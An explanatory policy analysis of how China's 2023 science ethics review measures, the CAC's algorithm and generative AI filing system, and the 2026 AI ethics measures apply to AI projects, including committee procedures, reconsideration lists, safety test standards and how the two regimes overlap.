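# China's 2023 science ethics review measures, its algorithm filing rules, and what foreign analysts make of them

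## How the 2023 measures review an AI project

In China, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must review the ethics of their riskier research before it begins. The national rules for this review are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Ethics Measures. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies published them on 8 October 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. They apply to all of science and name artificial intelligence (AI), along with the life sciences and medicine, as a field whose institutions may need standing ethics committees. Separate rules require providers of certain online services to file details of their algorithms with the state. An AI company can be subject to both sets of rules, but different agencies run the two systems.

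### The agencies and the 2022 opinions

The filing rules belong to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan (2023) attributes the CAC's early lead in AI regulation to its original job of controlling online content. MOST deals mainly with research and development, and it did not co-sign the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industrial and commercial uses of AI, signed both. A table from the Carnegie Endowment (2022) shows a similar split, with online algorithms under the CAC, and ethics principles and review boards under MOST.

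MOST's position has changed since then. In 2023 the Communist Party made it the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology. Writing after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan describes MOST's part in domestic AI regulation as now "largely indirect" (*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). MIIT led the AI-specific ethics rules that ten departments issued in April 2026 (the 2026 AI Ethics Measures), according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). But MOST still writes ethics guidance. In guidelines for intelligent robot research issued on 30 November 2026, it asked developers to build in ways for people to suspend or stop the machine, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

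The 2023 Ethics Measures carry out opinions on the governance of science ethics that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2022. MOST wrote the draft, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the opinions into English as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The opinions set five principles: human wellbeing, the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. They make each institution responsible for the ethics of its own research and require those in fields such as AI to set up committees. They also call for a list of high-risk activities, a second review of those activities by experts, and sanctions ranging from an order to stop the work to a temporary ban on government-funded research. The opinions also called for a national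 society for science ethics, which China founded only on 27 November 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

The measures followed a medical scandal. In 2018 He Jiankui claimed to have made the world's first gene-edited baby, and in 2019 he was sentenced to three years in prison for offences that included forging ethical approval documents. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023), a China Daily report, connects the case with a rise in public awareness of ethical risk. By 2023 the government's stated concerns were more administrative, and Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) describes them as unclear responsibilities and nonstandard procedures. But much of the language in the measures is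 still medical, with many references to consent forms and laboratory animals.

The official notice, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), lists ten issuing bodies, and the CAC is not among them. The ten are MOST, MIIT, the ministries of education and of agriculture, the National Health Commission, the academies of sciences, social sciences and engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission.

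### From application to follow-up

If a company wants to train a chatbot on its customers' messages, it must first assess the project's ethical risks, using a method that its own ethics committee has written. Article 9 requires this assessment for every science and technology project, according to CSET's full English text of the rules, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). If the assessment places the project in one of four categories, the project leader must apply to the committee for review.

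The four categories in Article 2 are broad. The first covers research on people, including work that uses their personal data, and the chatbot falls under it because of the messages. The second covers research on laboratory animals. The third covers projects that don't directly involve people or animals but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The fourth covers any other work that laws or state rules require to undergo ethics review. A model that used no personal data would most likely fall under the third category, which depends on the company first recognising the risk.

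The application describes the project and why it is necessary, the risks the team foresees, its safeguards and emergency plan, and how it will announce the results. The team also details its qualifications, ethics training and funding, explains where the data came from, declares any conflicts of interest, and signs a promise to respect research ethics.

Under the 2023 Ethics Measures, a committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. At least five must attend a meeting, with the different kinds of member present, and a decision needs two-thirds of those attending, so as few as four people can approve a project. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (*Chinese Medical Ethics*), compare this with the rules for medical research on people,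 which require more than half of the whole committee (eight votes on a committee of fifteen). They interpret the lower threshold as a concession to small or new committees outside medicine.

Article 15(5) sets the test for an AI project. The committee checks that the team's handling of data complies with national rules on data security and personal information, and that there is a suitable plan for monitoring data risks and responding to emergencies. It also checks that the design, implementation and use of the algorithms, models and systems follow the principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. The ethical risk assessment must be reasonable, and users must be adequately protected. The Ministry of Science and Technology's Chinese text also requires the algorithms to meet "relevant national requirements" (符合国家有关要求), which brings other agencies' rules into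 the ethics review. The CSET translation omits this condition.

Like any other project under review, an AI project must also have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable for its benefits. The measures provide no test or score for any of these criteria, so whether a committee finds a chatbot "controllable" depends a good deal on who its members are and how carefully they examine it.

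The committee normally decides within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, but can extend that in special circumstances. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and then review it again, or reject it. An applicant who disagrees can appeal to the same committee. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. If the plan changes in a way that may alter the risks, the project leader must report the change promptly, and the committee may start a new review.

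The chair can pick two members to review a project without a full meeting if its risks are minimal, if it only makes a small change to an approved plan, or if the matter is a routine follow-up. If the two have doubts, disagree or give a negative opinion, the case goes to a full meeting. Article 52 defines minimal risk as the routine risk of daily life or of a health check-up, a standard that is easier to apply to a blood test than to a language model. Emergency reviews, for events such as a public health crisis, must finish within 72 hours, including any second review by experts. Article 39 forbids using an emergency as an excuse to lower standards.

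### The list and the second review

For some projects the committee's approval is only preliminary. MOST keeps a list of activities that need "expert reconsideration", a second review by a panel that a ministry or a provincial authority sets up. The list of 2023 has seven items:

1. research on synthesising new species with a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment;
2. research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and grows them into individuals in an animal's womb;
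3. basic research that changes the genetic material or inheritance of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos;
4. clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces to treat neurological and mental illness;
5. development of human–machine fusion systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
6. development of algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
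7. development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The last three items concern AI. According to China Electronics News, the 2026 AI Ethics Measures carried them over. Item 5 is the least clear. Item 4 already covers implants for patients, so item 5 presumably covers other devices that join a person closely to a machine. A companion chatbot can also strongly affect someone's emotions, but it is unclear whether a conversation counts as "fusion".

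Item 6 is the one that could apply to the company with the chatbot. A news feed that selects what millions of people read would seem to fit it. Whether a customer service bot does is less clear, and depends partly on the wording. In CSET's English translation, a system need only be able to mobilise opinion *or* channel social awareness, but the Chinese original has "and" (和), as does the China Daily report. If a system needs both abilities, fewer will qualify.

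Item 7 covers systems that are highly autonomous and operate in dangerous settings. Software that drives a car would be an obvious candidate, while a program that only advises a doctor probably would not. All three items depend on what a system does to people or where it operates, and none mentions a model's size or general ability. MOST can change the list at any time. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research?*, a guide to the rules by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says that decisions about what to list take into account how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how necessary the activity is.

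If the project is on the list, the company sends its application file and the committee's preliminary opinion to the provincial authority or the ministry in charge of its industry. That body appoints at least five experts, including specialists in the field and in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot take part. Approval needs two-thirds of all the experts, not just those who attend, so a panel of five needs at least four votes in favour. The authority normally answers within 30 days, which brings the usual wait for a listed project to about two months. The committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion and checks the project at least every six months. If the risks change significantly, the project goes through both stages again. Article 34 waives the second review where ethics compliance is already a condition of state approval.

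The panel first judges the committee's opinion. Under Article 29, it considers whether the opinion complied with the law and with ethics requirements, and whether it assessed the project's risks and safeguards fully and reasonably, taking account of China's technological needs. The experts may add other matters if they think it necessary, and they can call in the committee or the researchers to explain themselves. But they do not have to examine the model or run their own assessment. In the design's favour, nobody can tell whether a risk assessment was reasonable without forming some view of the risk, so a conscientious panel will end up looking at the project anyway. A hurried panel, however, could review only the paperwork and still meet the requirements of Article 29.

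The quality of the panels will also differ from place to place. Zhou and colleagues report that Sichuan province was already recruiting a pool of ethics experts, who needed, among other things, a senior professional title or a doctorate. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and others had started similar work. Zhou and colleagues still expect inconsistent standards because nobody had much experience to draw on, and warn that some risky projects could get through as a result.

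### The developer as first reviewer

The most obvious weakness is that the company chooses its own reviewers, since it sets up the committee, funds it and gives it an office. Under Article 5, the committee also decides whether a project is on the list, so an outside panel sees only the projects the committee passes on. Zhou and colleagues think it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report their own listed projects, because some will avoid review on purpose and others through poor management. They describe existing committees that simply stamped funding applications to meet a deadline, and say most institutes and companies working on AI and other new technologies had no committee yet. They give no figures for this and were writing within months of the rules taking effect, so their account is better evidence of how the system began than of how it works now.

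The measures partly address this problem. Article 4 obliges the institution to protect the committee's independence, and Article 7 requires the committee to include members from outside the institution. Committee members and the experts on a reconsideration panel must step aside when they have a conflict of interest. A member who helps falsify documents or abuses the position can be punished personally. Anyone may report a violation to the institution or the authorities. These are real safeguards, but the company still picks the outside members, and the rules set no minimum number of them.

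Institutions report to the government through a national registration platform. An institution must register its committee there within 30 days of setting it up, along with the committee's members, charter and working rules. It must register each listed project within 30 days of approval, along with the project plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it must also report on the committee's work and the progress of its listed projects. Officials can therefore see a listed project in some detail, but only after it is approved. The rules don't require an individual entry for an ordinary project, which may appear only in the committee's annual report.

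Outsiders see less of the review process. The platform's user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, 2023), describes login-only accounts for supervising authorities, institutions, committees and research teams, but no public search page. Article 3 requires institutions to publish their review system and procedures, but not their decisions.

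The measures also leave important terms unclear. A company that works on AI must have a committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, but the measures don't define "sensitive". Gu, You and colleagues (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, regret the gap because this word decides which companies carry the duty. They read it as falling on companies with sensitive work and a considerable need for review. The Zhong Lun guide treats the same article as a duty on AI companies in general. Because these two large law firms disagree, a start-up can hardly be sure whether it needs a committee. Article 52 doesn't help much either, since it defines ethical risk as a risk identified "from an ethical perspective".

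A company that has no committee, or whose committee isn't able to do the review, must commission a qualified outside committee in writing. Ministries can also write special rules for their own fields. Gu and colleagues point out that the 2023 draft would have required these rules to be at least as strict as the national ones. The final Article 54 requires only that they fit the "spirit" of the 2023 Ethics Measures.

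Article 47 lists violations and refers to other laws for the penalties. The violations include forging an approval, starting without one, going beyond its scope, and running a listed project that has not passed both reviews. Gu and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, under which the authorities can take back public research money, confiscate illegal gains, and order an offender to correct its conduct. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties, and temporarily bar the offender from publicly funded research and from applying for research permits.

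This is a serious threat to a university laboratory that depends on state grants. A private AI company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, and if the project has earned nothing yet, there are no gains to confiscate. In an ordinary case, that leaves only an order to correct the violation. The company also conducts the first investigation itself, unless it or its head is under suspicion. In that case the authority above it investigates, or the provincial science department if there is no such authority.

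## The rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and the filing system they share

Once a company puts its chatbot online, it must also follow rules led by the CAC. These rules cover services rather than research, so most duties under them begin when the public can use the product. Separate regulations cover recommendation algorithms (in force since 1 March 2022), synthetic media (10 January 2023) and generative AI (15 August 2023).

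The regulations all require a service to file with the CAC if it has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation. Roughly, this means the service can influence what many people think or get them to act together. None of the regulations defines the phrase, so the CAC has a good deal of freedom to decide which services it covers.

### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 provisions apply to anyone who uses algorithms to provide information to internet users in mainland China. Article 2 names algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work, according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview for the law firm Han Kun, points out that this definition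 covers news feeds, short-video apps, search engines and online shops.

Many of the duties concern content. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" and stop the spread of illegal information. They must not manipulate trending-topic lists to influence public opinion. Other duties protect users and workers. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. A shop can't use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, and a delivery platform must take care over how its algorithms set pay and working time.

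The recommendation algorithm provisions mention ethics in three places. Article 4 requires providers to "observe social morality and ethics", and Article 8 bans algorithms that violate ethics, for example by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 7 more concretely requires providers to set up a system for "technology ethics review", along with systems for data security, user registration and fraud prevention. This duty applies even to providers that don't have to file. But the provisions don't specify who should carry out the review or what it should examine, and they don't require providers to show anyone the result.

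The authorities can warn a provider that ignores Article 7 and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), unless another law already sets a penalty. For a large platform, suspension would be the more serious penalty, because the fine is negligible and a news feed is nearly useless without updates.

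If a service meets the public opinion test, its provider must file the algorithm under Article 24 and carry out a security assessment under Article 27.

### Synthetic media

The Chinese central government's rules on synthetic media, or "deep synthesis", date from 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They cover technology that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Their examples include question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules apply to customer service chatbots as well as face-swapping apps. China Law Translate, a website that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, translated the text as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

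Providers must verify their users' real identities, check what users enter and what the system produces, and act against false information. They must conspicuously label content that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a realistic virtual scene. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to get that person's consent.

The filing duty is wider than in the 2022 provisions because it also covers "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to other providers. Launching a new product or function that meets the public opinion test requires a security assessment. Anyone offering a tool that generates faces or voices, or content that might affect national security or the national image, must also carry out an assessment or hire a professional body to do so. App stores have to check a service's assessment and filing, which makes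 it harder for a company to skip them.

Article 7 of the synthetic media rules again requires ethics review, which China Law Translate renders as "scientific ethics reviews". Both regulations use the Chinese term 科技伦理审查, which later appeared in the title of the 2023 Ethics Measures. Article 7 covers only service providers, so it doesn't require a company that just supplies a model to others to have an ethics review system, though that company must still follow the filing rules.

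### Generative AI and the research exclusion

MOST signed the generative AI rules, along with the CAC and five other bodies. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those that customers use through a programming interface (API). China Law Translate has translated the rules as the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

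Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing it under these rules. The exclusion ends when the laboratory opens the model to the public, and some of the duties then apply to work it did long before the release. Article 7 requires providers to train on data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label training data. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its data came from and how its algorithms work.

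Providers must also prevent discrimination and uphold the "Core Socialist Values". If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Under Article 17, services that meet the public opinion test need a security assessment and a filing.

The generative AI rules are less specific about ethics than the two earlier regulations. Article 4 tells providers and users to "respect social mores, ethics, and morality", but nothing requires an ethics review. The omission is surprising because this is the only one of the three regulations that MOST signed. It probably makes little difference to most chatbots, though, because they also count as synthetic media, and Article 7 of the synthetic media rules requires their providers to have an ethics review system.

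### Filing an algorithm

A provider must make the basic filing within 10 working days of starting a service. In an online system, it enters its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The list of these items in Article 24 of the 2022 provisions doesn't mention the ethics review that Article 7 requires.

The national or provincial internet regulator then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it must issue a filing number and publish the entry. If they aren't, it must refuse the filing and explain why. Article 25 gives no other ground for refusal, so on paper the regulator only checks documents. Under Article 28, the authorities can also assess an algorithm's security and order the provider to fix any problems they find. Once a provider has its number, it must display it on its website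 or app, with a link to the public entry. It has 10 working days to report any change to the filed details and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the service. A provider that used false information to get its number can lose it and be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

The public sees very little of what companies submit. When the CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on the social media platform Weibo described adding search, discussion and sharing popularity, then multiplying the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du (2022) remark in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could essentially have guessed this.

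Sheehan and Du found from screenshots of the registry's user manual that companies had to name every dataset they trained on, whether open-source or self-built, and give its source. They also had to declare whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. None of this appeared in the public entries. Other pages had titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual didn't show their contents. Officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

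Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry didn't give the government the algorithms themselves or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed. They also doubted whether the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received, and cited a report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language in a meeting with CAC officials. Still, they thought even a rough picture of the country's influential algorithms was useful, since officials could see what they were missing and ask for more.

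The forms may have changed since then. On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the old registry and moved the filing of algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and blockchain services to a single website, according to its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice describes the move as a way to standardise filing and make it more convenient, and doesn't announce any change to what companies must submit.

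### Filing a generative AI service

Under the text of the 2023 rules, a chatbot goes through the same procedure as a news feed, because Article 17 refers providers to the algorithm filing rules. In practice, the CAC added a much more demanding process. The most detailed account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, who read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

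A company normally began with the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality. If it planned to offer a generative AI product to the public, it then had to complete a fuller filing. It tested its model and submitted a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also created test accounts so that the provincial internet regulator could try the model before launch. If the regulator disliked the answers, the company adjusted the model and officials tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.

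Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only passed documents to Beijing. Some lawyers also said that the CAC used outside contractors for the testing. Under the formal procedure in the CAC's notices, companies apply through their local office, and only the national CAC can complete the filing of a generative AI service.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. A company could hardly "fail", since it could always change its model and try again, but it couldn't launch until the model was accepted,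 which could take a long time. Zhang's description better fits apps that use a model someone else has already filed, since these apps now need only a local registration.

In the interviews, held from April to June 2024, the lawyers described a process that kept changing. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce its cost to companies.

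### The test standard

All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected the official tests to focus mainly on content, although the CAC doesn't publish its questions. The standard for companies' own tests is public. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023. Its revised technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, followed in February 2024 and added a clause on the security of the hardware and software supply chain.

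A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET has translated it as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 types of risk:

- eight concern violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information;
- nine concern discrimination;
- five concern commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets;
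- seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy;
- two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

To test for these risks, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each risk in the first two groups, political content and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them. A company therefore can't meet it just by adding a keyword filter to a model that gives too many unsafe answers, although it must also have a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

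Because a model could score well on such a test by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, the company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The standard requires a model to refuse only requests that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

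Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check the data again after collecting it.

It is harder to judge how strictly companies follow all this. The prefix GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix "for reference". But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped draft it, which suggests they found the numbers achievable. In a note to the translation, CSET questions whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

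### How many services have filed

The CAC had accepted 190 generative AI services by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, counted 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that another 446 services in 2025 brought the total to 748.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official total, 1,245 filings as of 31 October 2026, about four times the figure at the end of 2024. Some newer filings cover AI that runs on phones. In July 2026 the regulator announced seven of these, including Apple Intelligence, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

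Apps and functions that call a filed model through an API are counted separately because they register with a local office. There were 435 of them at the end of 2025 and 955 by 31 October 2026. An app must display the name of the model it uses, with its filing or registration number. Neither total includes entries in the older algorithm registry, where a model can appear more than once. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, as the provider of a consumer chatbot and as a technical supporter for business customers.

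The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up or are still waiting. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had filed successfully. Many of the rest may never have applied, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may not have planned to offer their models to the public.

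## Where ethics review and algorithm filing meet

A chatbot can go through both ethics review and filing. The ethics committee looks at the plan before work begins, and the CAC looks at the finished service shortly before or after its launch.

| | Ethics review | Filing with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before research or development, with regular follow-up | Before launch for generative AI services; within 10 working days after launch for an ordinary algorithm |
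| Who decides | The developer's committee, then an outside panel for listed projects | Provincial and national internet regulators |
| Lead agency | MOST for science as a whole, MIIT for AI | CAC |
| Main risks | Harm to people, unfairness, weak human control, misuse of data | Illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination, harm to users |
| What outsiders see | The institution's review procedures | Lists of filed services and short descriptions of algorithms |

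Ethics review and algorithm filing can each catch problems the other misses. An ethics committee can stop a project before it starts, but it has no finished model to test and must guess how the system will behave. By the time the CAC can test a chatbot's answers, the developer may have used the model internally for months.

The line between research and service isn't always clear. A 2024 guide from Chongqing's science bureau, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, extends ethics review to supplying and using AI as well as developing it. On filing, Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at Han Kun, warn in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a test version can count as a public service once it has enough users. A company running a large trial could therefore be subject to both procedures.

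### The test they share

The overlap is clearest in item 6 of the reconsideration list, which covers the development of systems that have 舆论社会动员能力 (the capacity to mobilise public opinion) and 社会意识引导能力 (the capacity to guide social consciousness). The filing rules apply to services with 舆论属性或者社会动员能力 (public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation). As written, item 6 is narrower because it requires both capacities, while either property is enough to require filing.

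In practice, the filing test is very broad. Xie and Zhao interpret it using 2018 rules on security assessments, which list forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and mini-programs as examples. In their experience, a service could meet the test simply because it was open to the public or its users could comment or post.

If ethics committees read item 6 broadly, almost every public chatbot in China would need review by an outside panel. The CAC's list has well over a thousand generative AI services, so the panels would have a lot of work. Many systems would also go through two government reviews, which is a reasonable practical argument for an exemption.

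### Whether filing counted under Article 34

The 2023 Ethics Measures already had an exemption in Article 34, but it didn't mention algorithms. It lets a listed project skip expert reconsideration if the state controls the activity through measures "such as administrative examination and approval" (CSET's translation) and those controls include compliance with ethical requirements.

The words "such as" allow for controls other than formal approval. Generative AI filing may well be one, since a company can't launch its chatbot until the regulator accepts the filing. The rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media also require providers to have an ethics review system, so ethics is at least part of what the CAC regulates.

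But an ordinary algorithm filing doesn't look much like an approval. The regulator checks whether the documents are complete, and the company may already have launched the service. Liu Tianlong (2025) writes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the legal nature of filing is disputed, and argues for treating it as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records information without granting a right. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, another Chinese legal article, argues that the filing authority's duties are to receive the materials and review the procedure. If that is all filing involves, it is hard to see how ethics could be a condition of it.

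In October 2023, Gu and colleagues gave clinical trials and work with human genetic resources as likely examples of what Article 34 covers. These activities need state approval, and ethics is part of the decision. They didn't mention algorithm filing, and they expected practice to settle the article's exact scope. Before 2026, a company with a recommendation algorithm therefore had little basis for skipping the panel. A company with a generative AI service had a better argument, but nothing in the text confirmed it.

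### What Article 26 settled

The 2026 AI Ethics Measures explicitly link ethics review to algorithm filing. Article 26 covers AI activities subject to "registration, filing, or administrative approval", including deep synthesis (synthetic media), algorithmic recommendation and generative AI services, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). These activities may skip expert reconsideration if the controls on them include compliance with ethical requirements. The August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), contained the same exemption.

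MIIT presents the exemption in China Electronics News as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden. But Article 26 doesn't exempt every filed system, because its ethics condition must also be met, and the translations differ on what that condition requires. In CSET's translation of the draft, ethics must be "a condition for approval and a component of regulatory oversight", while Geopolitechs's translation of the final text has "a condition for approval or regulatory content".

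The Chinese text could mean "and" or "or", because only a listing comma separates the two phrases (审批条件、监管内容, "approval conditions, regulatory content") in the final version reprinted by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所, 2026). "Or" seems the better reading because filing and registration have no formal approval conditions about ethics, so if Article 26 required one, it would exempt almost nothing in the areas it names.

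Even with "or", generative AI is an awkward case because the rules written for it don't require an ethics review. A chatbot's developer would do better to rely on the synthetic media rules, which require one.

Timing is a further problem, because ethics review comes before development and filing at or near launch. Xie, Ren and Zhou read Article 26 as covering activities that have already completed a registration or filing that includes ethics review. On that reading, a new model couldn't use the exemption because its developer would have nothing on file yet, so the exemption would mainly benefit later versions of existing services. But Article 26 doesn't mention completion, so a company could argue that it qualifies just by working in an area where filing is compulsory. This second reading would reduce the burden on companies more, as MIIT intends, but it might mean that nobody outside the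 company examined the project until it was ready to launch.

Article 26 also doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies for the exemption. The committee will presumably make the first decision, since it already decides whether a project is on the list.

The exemption removes only the outside panel's review. The committee, or a commissioned outside reviewer, must still review the project. The follow-up review every six months and the entry on the national platform should also still be required, because they apply to every project on the list, whether or not a panel has reviewed it.

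For a company with its own committee, though, the panel is the only ethics reviewer it has no part in choosing. Generative AI filing partly makes up for the lack of panel review, since officials test the model itself, which a panel doesn't have to do. But they mainly test content. If a chatbot doesn't go through panel review, officials may therefore still check its answers closely, but the developer's own committee remains the main judge of whether people can control it.

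### Proof of ethics review at filing

Geopolitechs makes a stronger claim about the link in the introduction to its translation, which says the 2026 rules require companies "to submit proof of ethical review during algorithm filing". If this were right, the condition in Article 26 would be easy to apply, because the CAC would have evidence that a committee had reviewed the system.

Neither the 37 articles in the translation nor the Chinese text contains such a duty. Article 26 lets a company skip a panel in some circumstances but adds nothing to the filing.

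The known filing documents don't support the claim either. An undated Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its algorithm security responsibilities, a security self-assessment report and the text for publication. The documents that Bit Wise described for the fuller generative AI filing in 2024 didn't include an ethics certificate.

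Still, companies probably discuss ethics review in their filings. According to Xie and Zhao, the responsibilities statement and the self-assessment report cover a company's organisation, internal rules and safeguards in substantial detail. A company required to have an ethics review system could describe it there. Zhong Lun wrote in October 2023 that an "active and functional" ethics committee had become "a vital assessment criterion" for AI companies registering their algorithms.

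This suggests that regulators check whether a company has a committee, but not whether the committee reviewed the algorithm in question. If so, the exemption in Article 26 may rest on a fairly light ethics check. Some provincial offices may ask for more than the standard documents, but on this evidence Geopolitechs overstates what companies must submit.

### What else changed in 2026

The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued, although MIIT announced it only in early April. MOST still coordinates science ethics nationally, but MIIT now leads on AI and interprets the new rules. The two ministries draw up the AI reconsideration list with other departments, whereas MOST published the 2023 list alone.

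The CAC didn't issue the 2023 Ethics Measures, but it is one of the ten bodies that issued the 2026 text, according to the list in SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), an article for European readers who follow Chinese standards. The agency that runs the filing system has therefore agreed to Article 26, which relies on that system. The draft had eleven issuing bodies. The culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out before the final version, and the education ministry joined.

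The duty to set up a committee looks stricter in the final version, which drops the draft's limit to institutions "with the necessary prerequisites". *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, translates the dropped phrase as "where conditions permit" and lists its removal among the "minor changes". Geopolitechs goes further and describes committees as compulsory for every company that develops AI. But Article 9 of the final text refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures and its undefined test of "sensitive" research, so a small AI company still can't be sure whether it needs a committee.

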